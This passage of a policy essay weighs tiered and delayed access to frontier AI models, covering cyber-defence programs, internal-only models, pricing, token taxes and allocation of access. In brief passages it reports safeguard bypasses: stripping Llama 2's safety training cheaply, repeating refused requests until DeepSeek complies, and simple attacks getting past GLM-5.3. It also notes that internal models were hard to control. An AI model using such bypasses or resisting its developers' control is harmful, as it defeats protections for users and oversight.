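The best argument for the scheme is that it limits precautions to the models that pose the danger. A small teaching model can stay free to download, while the developer of a frontier model can still monitor for misuse, repair safeguards and revoke access. A developer who publishes the weights permanently loses that control. Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200.

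The weakness is in how Toh and Jain sort systems. They consider capability, autonomy, field of use, and purpose and safety record, and place each system in the highest tier that any one of these indicates. An agent that works for long periods with authority to act on its own would tend to fall in the frontier tier, even if it is otherwise unremarkable. That could include coding agents that people now run on a $20 plan. Restricting those to vetted organisations would exclude millions of people, many of whom only want to fix a website.

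Toh and Jain propose giving a system with a good safety record the widest access its tier permits. But in the frontier tier, even the widest access is limited to vetted organisations. The scheme also sets no date for moving a model down a tier after an equally capable one becomes freely available.

Certifying each system's tier would also take time. Toh and Jain prefer that an independent body do it, since developers can't verify themselves impartially and laws change slowly. If certification took three months, it would use up half of a six-month window before anyone outside got access.

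### Defenders first, or everyone with safeguards

Defenders given early access during a delay can fix flaws that attackers would otherwise find later, a benefit that a plain delay lacks and that lasts after the delay ends. In the example where the model is worth $8 a month to each user, a two-month delay loses $20 million. If each month of early access also prevented $60 million of later damage, the same delay would produce a net gain of $100 million. For this reason, AISI describes the lag in open-weight models as preparation time.

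The main difficulty is that a fix protects people only after they install it. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested GLM-5.3 on fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet shipped to users. By working backwards from the code changes, the model built attacks on six Firefox releases. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the cost at roughly $1,000 for each. A program that produces thousands of fixes can therefore also give attackers thousands of hints. Software companies can reduce this risk by shipping a fix as soon as they publish it, but hospitals and factories often can't update that fast.

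Early access also does less for people outside the chosen group. Gorsky argues that the threat will reach Africa in months, while training people and building computing capacity there will take years. A bank in Addis Ababa benefits when Microsoft fixes Windows, but the delay doesn't make the bank's own software any safer.

The alternative is to give everyone the model with safeguards, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Most people never ask for an exploit, so they keep nearly all the benefit. But people can get around safeguards, as Amazon's researchers did within days of the launch. A developer that hosts its model can then close the gap and ban accounts, which the developer of an open-weight model can't do. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards.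 Anthropic was testing a competitor's model against its own, but AISI found a similar weakness in DeepSeek V4-Pro, which often complied after a refusal when testers simply repeated the request.

There is good reason to stop restricting an ability once an open-weight model has it, but that reason doesn't apply to the next model, which will again be months ahead of anything attackers can download. Some critics think open-weight models have already settled the debate over restricting access. Risky Business News' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* took this view after the cyber security agencies of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that AI was speeding up attacks. The critics' advice that defenders should assume attackers already have the tools is sound.

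### A right to access and the difference between late and never

Crowcroft and colleagues argue that people have a right to AI because it learns from public knowledge, and they object to letting companies choose who benefits. They compare models to public libraries, and worry that people with premium models can outperform those who spent years acquiring a skill. During a safety delay, even fewer people have that advantage than when any paying customer can use the model.

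But the public's contribution doesn't easily extend to a model's most dangerous results. People wrote the programming manuals that Mythos learned from, but nobody had discovered the flaws it finds in a hospital's software. A supporter of the right could reply that it need only cover ordinary uses, with safeguards for the rest. The right would then strongly support releasing a model like Fable 5 but only weakly support releasing one like Mythos.

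Crowcroft and colleagues also note that patents and copyrights expire, after which anyone may use the work. The comparison fits a temporary delay quite well, since a patent excludes people for years before it expires. The same comparison counts heavily against exclusion with no end date.

The worked example also supports this. In its first version, keeping the 20 million people out for two years would cost them $2.4 billion, but the damage avoided would stay at $900 million because attackers would have caught up after six months. Someone who has to wait two months for a model has a different complaint from an Ethiopian who can't sign up for Claude and has been given no date for access.

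A delay that applies to every new model lies somewhere between the two. People who wait eventually get each model, but if they compete with others who get it immediately, as the programmer in Lagos might with the rival in Boston, repeated short delays put them at a permanent disadvantage.

### Keeping the strongest models inside the company

The calculation so far covers misuse by outsiders. Delaying wider access reduces that risk but can also concentrate power among insiders. If only 200 organisations have a model, fewer people could misuse it, but those organisations can do things that their competitors, customers and critics can't. RUSI notes that early access can protect a company from competition and help it win government contracts. This concentration of power can keep growing for as long as the restriction lasts, because insiders can use their lead to get further ahead.

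The extreme case is a model that never leaves its developer. Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) reported that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. In internal tests, both companies had found these models, which were far more powerful than their public ones, hard to contain or control. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop.

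Limiting a model to internal use prevents customers from misusing it and lets the developer study it before deciding on a release that may be hard to reverse. In response to the report, OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

But a model that is hard to control is also a danger to the company running it, and possibly to people outside. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. Internal use also gives one company the full benefit of the model while the public gets none. Outsiders would struggle to tell how large that advantage was, since measures such as Raschka's count only public models. Supporters of internal use can reply that release would add the risk of misuse without removing the danger of losing control. That is a good argument against release, but it doesn't justify letting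 the company use the model freely in the meantime.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed restricting that internal use. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines a law for frontier developers that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. The law would also impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

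When Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, outsiders waited while the company could use the model. Under Amodei's proposal, the developer would wait before using a model in its own research to help build a successor, but could in principle sell the model to customers during that time. A delay for customers mainly protects against misuse, while a delay in the developer's research gives people time to find problems before they carry over into a stronger system and limits how quickly one company can use AI to pull ahead.

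The delays also add up differently. If customers get every model 60 days late, they stay 60 days behind. If a developer waits 60 to 90 days before each new generation, four waits total 8 to 12 months. Its work, and all its customers' access to later models, could be set back by up to that long, though the actual loss would be smaller because researchers could continue with the help of older models.

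Axios reported in December that David Sacks had called the plan "regulatory capture". The worry is that large companies can afford to comply with rules that keep smaller competitors out. The risk assessments and outside tests could well have that effect, but the wait would affect the leading companies most, since it would apply only to a developer with a much stronger model.

Competition from countries the law doesn't cover is a more serious difficulty. By Raschka's measure, the best Chinese open-weight model was 93 days behind the best public closed model in December, so a 90-day wait is about as long as the public lead. But the lead would shrink by the full 90 days only if the American developer stopped making progress during the wait, and its private models may put it further ahead than its public ones show.

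## Designing tiers that protect and reach more people

How a developer or government restricts a model determines how many harmless users lose access. The seven steps below are meant to keep that number low without giving up the protection the restrictions provide.

### 1. Name the capability

A restriction can apply to a named model, to any model trained with a certain amount of computation, or to an ability that a test can measure. Naming a model is quickest, but it doesn't help anyone predict whether the next one will be restricted. Training computation is easy to measure, but Toh and Jain point out that the level of ability it corresponds to changes as training becomes more efficient. They would rely mainly on tests of dangerous abilities to decide which models belong in the frontier tier.

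One such test is ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can build working attacks on flaws in a browser engine. Opus 4.8 scored 40 percent, Mythos Preview 69 percent and Mythos 5 78 percent, according to The Decoder. A developer could restrict exploit writing in models that score above 60 percent and leave Opus 4.8 unrestricted. Any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and testers would have to keep some questions secret to prevent gaming.

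A definition that moves with the frontier is a sign of failure. The White House framework covers models with "state-of-the-art" abilities, so some model will always qualify, even if criminals can already download an equally dangerous one. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covers as something outsiders didn't know.

### 2. Restrict only that capability

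Withholding the whole model is the safest choice when safeguards are weak, and Anthropic gave that reason for holding back Mythos Preview. But then a translator can't use the model because someone else could use it to attack web browsers. Blocking only the dangerous requests, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, preserves most of the benefit.

Developers can also lift safeguards one domain at a time. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it planned to let selected researchers use the model without its biology and chemistry safeguards while keeping the cyber safeguards on. By November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) directed biologists and security teams to separate application programs, so a vaccine researcher doesn't have to prove security experience.

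A filter that is too broad will block many people doing unrelated work. Reviewers can check for this by classifying a random sample of blocked requests each month. If 95 percent were ordinary debugging, the developer should narrow the filter or send doubtful requests to an older model, which would disrupt those users' work less than a refusal.

### 3. Publish the criteria

Publishing the criteria for an access tier helps honest applicants prepare and lets them challenge bad decisions, but it also helps attackers fake eligibility. A developer can get most of the advantages of both publication and secrecy by publishing a list of the evidence it requires and keeping its fraud checks secret.

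The Federation of American Scientists notes that the US government's "trusted partner" status has no established criteria. Even published criteria can be too vague to show applicants whether they qualify. A developer could test this by asking applicants to predict whether they will be accepted. If their predictions are no more accurate than chance, the criteria need to be clearer. Heavy lobbying is another warning sign, because organisations have less reason to lobby when they know how to qualify.

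### 4. Admit by role

Choosing the organisations with the widest reach protects many people for each organisation admitted, but it favours companies that are already large. Choosing by nationality is simple to enforce, and sanctions sometimes require it, but nationality is a poor guide to what someone will do with a model.

Choosing applicants by role means looking at what they are responsible for, such as maintaining a hospital records system or responding to attacks on a country's banks. Applicants in different roles can then offer different evidence. An open-source maintainer can point to years of public work on a project, while a government security team can provide a letter from a ministry.

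A program can combine these choices. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders* (2026) offers Mythos 5.2 to verified public-sector security teams through AWS GovCloud, Amazon's cloud for US government work. A city security team in Ohio can qualify because of its job, but one in Accra would have to apply through the general program.

Role-based admission fails when the requirements still favour large organisations. If every applicant needs two certified testers, a bank can qualify easily, but a volunteer who maintains software the bank depends on can't.

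### 5. Provide an appeal

Letting people reapply to the same team takes little extra work, but the team may repeat its mistake. A reviewer who took no part in the first decision is better. An outside panel is more independent still, but it would need access to confidential information and would probably take longer. The Federation of American Scientists wants federally funded research centres in the United States to check the government's model assessments, and those centres could plausibly hear appeals too.

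Appeals have to be fast. If a restriction lasts six months and an appeal takes two, a successful applicant is still restricted for a third of the period. If no appeals succeed, the reviewers may just be approving the original decisions, and if most succeed, the first check is too strict.

### 6. Set a date or a test for widening access

A fixed date for widening access lets people plan, but the danger may not have passed by then. Waiting until the model passes a test, such as an outside trial in which safeguards stop nearly all attacks, follows the danger more closely but could keep people waiting indefinitely. Combining the two works better. For example, the developer could promise to widen access after six months, or sooner if an open-weight model matches the restricted model's score. It would have to publish its evidence for any extension.

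Vague promises are much less useful. In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) promised to release models like Mythos generally "in the near future", and Fable 5 came out 18 days later. In June, Anthropic said it would "soon" expand access to Mythos 5 through a broader program, but security teams couldn't apply until October. A company left out in June couldn't tell whether to wait or buy something else. A "temporary" tier is effectively permanent if it has no end date or if the developer keeps extending it without new evidence.

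### 7. Publish who was admitted and refused

Publishing a list of names allows the closest scrutiny, but it could help attackers choose targets. It is usually enough to publish counts by country, size and role, along with how long decisions took. The developer can combine countries with very few applicants so that nobody can identify those applicants.

Higher refusal rates for applicants from poor countries are a sign of failure, but only if the applicants being compared have similar roles. Suppose a developer refuses 12 of 20 government security teams from poor countries and 5 of 20 from rich ones. If country made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in twenty. The developer should find out which requirement accounts for the gap and whether that requirement reduces risk.

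Refusal rates also miss people who never apply. A program could report no refusals in Ethiopia simply because nobody there can open an account.

### Making commercial tiers affordable

Wheeler, in *The AI revolution threatens a 'token divide'*, warns that falling prices alone won't close the gap in access to AI. The price record supports this, because existing abilities get cheaper while the best model stays expensive. Frazier (2026), in *To Avoid a 'Tokenocracy,' Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems*, gives the example of housing courts, where landlords hire lawyers and tenants usually don't. Frazier expects unequal access to AI to tilt such cases further towards the side with more money. Five remedies could help narrow the gap in access.

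If providers linked prices to national income, a plan would cost about the same share of average income everywhere. At 2 percent, it would cost $4.50 a month in India, close to what OpenAI charges there for ChatGPT Go, and $1.80 in Nigeria. The Nigerian price would cover the $0.45 monthly cost of 20 daily questions to GPT-6 Luna, but not a plan that costs $2 a month to run. The main objection is that people could resell the discounted plans in richer countries. The discount would also go to people who don't need it, such as a well-paid engineer in Lagos.

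Free quotas would let everyone use the strongest model a little. A typical question to GPT-6.2 Astra costs 6 cents at its API price, so five questions a week would cost about $1.30 a month per user, or $130 million a month for 100 million users. OpenAI included a similar quota of GPT-5.5 messages in its Go plan earlier in 2026. The objection is that people would use much of the quota on questions a small model could answer. Letting users save unused questions would help a tenant who needs the best model only before a court date.

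Credits for schools and clinics are cheap by comparison. Even with GPT-6 Sol at high reasoning effort, which would cost the clinic described earlier $93 a month, supplying 10,000 clinics would cost about $11 million a year. Google, for example, already offers college students a free year of AI Pro. But credits run out, often after an institution has come to rely on one company's product. The model may also be a small part of the total cost, as in the Nigerian English program, so a clinic may need a grant for training and setup more than it needs credits.

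With public computing, a government or university runs models on its own machines. The chips needed for Kimi K3 cost $450,000, or roughly $9,400 a month over four years, before electricity and staff. That monthly sum would buy GPT-6 Sol for about 670 clinics at $14 each. Public computing therefore makes sense mainly when many people share the machines, or when users can't send their data abroad or can't get a commercial model. One example is Latam-GPT, which RUSI links to Latin America's first supercomputing centre.

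Funding language data would address the gap in quality between languages, which lower prices would not. The EU's official translations into Maltese are an existing example of publicly funded language data. If professional translation costs 10 cents a word, a million words would cost $100,000. One objection is that AI companies would get the data free and might do little with it. A funder could hold back part of the data as a test and publish each model's score, which would at least show which companies had improved their models.

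### Taxing AI use to pay for access

A token tax is a surcharge on the use of AI models. In *Position*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose collecting it as a percentage of the bill. The country where people use the model would get the money, so Kenya could tax Kenyan use of an American model.

Companies could underreport their tokens, so Irwin and colleagues propose that cloud providers check the counts. The provider would first try to verify the number of tokens from outside the model. If that failed, it would apply a standard rate based on average use. It would inspect the model's internal operation only as a last resort.

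In August, three members of the US House of Representatives introduced a bill to tax AI tokens. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* that major AI companies would pay 2 percent of the value of their tokens or 3 percent of their AI revenue, whichever is greater. The rates would rise if unemployment went above 5 percent.

According to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), the money from the bill would go to a new agency that creates jobs to offset AI layoffs. It would not pay for access to AI, though access would need only a small share of it. On $10 billion of revenue, the 3 percent rate would raise $300 million, and credits for 10,000 clinics would cost less than 4 percent of that.

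The Universal Service Fund may be a better model for funding access. It collects money from American telecom companies to subsidise phone and internet service for poor households, rural clinics, schools and libraries. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists expanding the fund as one way to tax data centres and cloud providers. The fund already subsidises many of the institutions that would need credits.

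The main objection to a token tax is that it could raise prices for the people it is supposed to help. If companies passed on a 10 percent tax, a $20 subscription would cost $22. Irwin and colleagues would exempt tokens that businesses use to produce other goods and services, to avoid discouraging investment, so a student could pay the tax even when a law firm doesn't. An Odia speaker would also pay about five times as much tax as an English speaker for the same text. Irwin and colleagues suggest setting different rates by language to address this.

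They also acknowledge unsolved problems, including how to tax people who run models on their own computers and how to stop the countries that host AI companies from blocking the tax. To widen access, it would be simpler to tax large developers' revenue, except from their cheapest plans. This would avoid counting tokens, and less of the cost would fall on poorer users.

### Sharing the protection without sharing the model

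A developer can widen access to a restricted cyber model through national cyber response teams, which warn organisations about attacks and help them recover. It could vet one team and reach hundreds of hospitals, banks and ministries. The developer would pay mostly for vetting and tokens, but the team would need staff who could act on the results.

Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes two options for middle powers shut out of the best models. They can align with the United States or China, offering data, energy or preferential treatment in return for access, or coordinate with each other. Low-income countries have less to offer, so sharing a regional team with neighbours may be more realistic. Competition between developers can also help. eWeek's *OpenAI Opens Cyber Model to EU While Anthropic Keeps Mythos Restricted* describes a case where Europeans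 could turn to a second supplier.

The strongest argument against admitting response teams is that some governments would use the model to spy on journalists or attack rivals. A developer can limit each team to defensive work on a list of systems and monitor its requests. If the team keeps asking about other systems, the developer should suspend it.

A shared testing service avoids most of this risk because it returns only findings. In Anthropic's Claude Security, a customer selects its own code for Mythos 5 to scan. The model returns a description of each flaw, severity and confidence ratings, and a suggested fix, which a person has to approve.

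When the scanning service launched with Mythos in August, it was open only to customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan, who paid standard token prices. A small hospital without that plan would need someone else to arrange the scan. A list of flaws can also help an attacker, so the service has to confirm who owns the code. If customers' lists of unfixed flaws keep growing, more scans won't make those customers safer.

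Fixing open-source software protects people who have no access to any of these services. By May 2026, Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. One flaw it found was in wolfSSL, a security library that billions of devices use. The flaw could have let an attacker create a convincing fake bank website. The maintainers' fix protected users in Addis Ababa as well as Boston once they updated their devices.

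Most of the other flaws took longer to deal with. Mythos estimated that it had found 6,202 serious flaws. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,094 as serious, which suggests that nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 are serious. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. Many reports were recent, but some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

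A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average. If each fix took one developer the full two weeks, fixing 3,900 flaws would take 150 years of work and cost $22.5 million at $150,000 a year. That is less than Anthropic's $35 million credit fund. Giving maintainers cash would probably protect more people than spending the same amount on further scanning.

### Regional models as an alternative

Countries that can't count on access to American models can develop their own. Besides Latam-GPT and Southeast Asia's SEA-LION, RUSI mentions UlizaLlama in Africa, Sarvam in India and several Arabic models. Developers of regional models can choose training data and tokenizers that suit local languages, and Sarvam's low token premium for Odia shows how much that can save. A regional model could also help a school or government office that needs to keep its data in the country.

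Neither Latam-GPT nor SEA-LION is a frontier model, and there is no good evidence that either comes close to one in general ability. RUSI cites them as political responses to restricted access but gives no test scores. They would be especially poor substitutes for frontier models in cyber defence. Even Kimi K3, one of the strongest open-weight models when it came out in July, scored only 32 percent on ExploitBench, according to Woodward and Rogoyski.

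Regional developers could show what they add by testing their model on local tasks against the best closed model and, if theirs builds on an open-weight model, against that model too. If the regional model did no better than the one it was built on, its funding would be better spent on language data that every developer could use.

### Allocating 100 places

Suppose a developer has a cyber model that can write exploits for unknown flaws, and the developer can safely supervise only 100 organisations. It gets applications from 80 large software vendors, 200 hospitals and 20 response teams in low-income countries. Each organisation would give ten people access to the model.

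Following the first two steps, the developer restricts only exploit writing and releases the model with that ability blocked. It also offers a scanning service, which shortens the queue because 180 of the hospitals only want someone to check software they wrote themselves. The other 20 have staff who run authorised break-in tests and need direct access.

The developer publishes its security requirements, and 12 of the hospitals, 14 of the response teams and all 80 vendors meet them. After giving places to the qualifying hospitals and response teams and holding back ten for appeals, the developer has 64 places left for vendors. It chooses the vendors whose products the hospitals and response teams depend on most. The other 16 vendors can use the scanning service.

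| Applicants | Applied | Places if chosen by size | Places if chosen by role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large vendors | 80 | 80 | 64 |
| Hospitals | 200 | 20 | 12 |
| Response teams | 20 | 0 | 14 |
| Held for appeals | – | 0 | 10 |

The developer then publishes its refusal rates, which are 20 percent for vendors, 30 percent for response teams and 40 percent for the hospitals that needed direct access. When it looks into the response teams' appeals, it finds that five of the six refused teams failed because their staff work on personal laptops. It lends each of those five teams five secure laptops for staff to share, which costs $37,500 at $1,500 per laptop. The five teams then take half of the places held for appeals.

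Admitting 19 response teams could increase the risk of misuse. If one in 5,000 users is dangerous, the 1,000 people with access would include 0.2 dangerous users on average. If response-team staff were five times as likely to misuse the model or lose control of an account, the average would rise to about 0.35. But the teams could check tax, payment and health systems that no large vendor maintains.

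That is a good trade if the 16 vendors without places can find most of their flaws through the scanning service. If they can't, and hundreds of millions of people use their products, some of them should get places before the smallest response teams. The developer can test this by giving the vendors' code to both the service and a team with direct access, then comparing the serious flaws each finds.

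The limit of 100 organisations should last only as long as the danger justifies it. The developer sets a date six months away for lifting the limit, and promises to lift it sooner if an open-weight model matches the restricted one at writing exploits. The developer can also add places before then if it can supervise more organisations.
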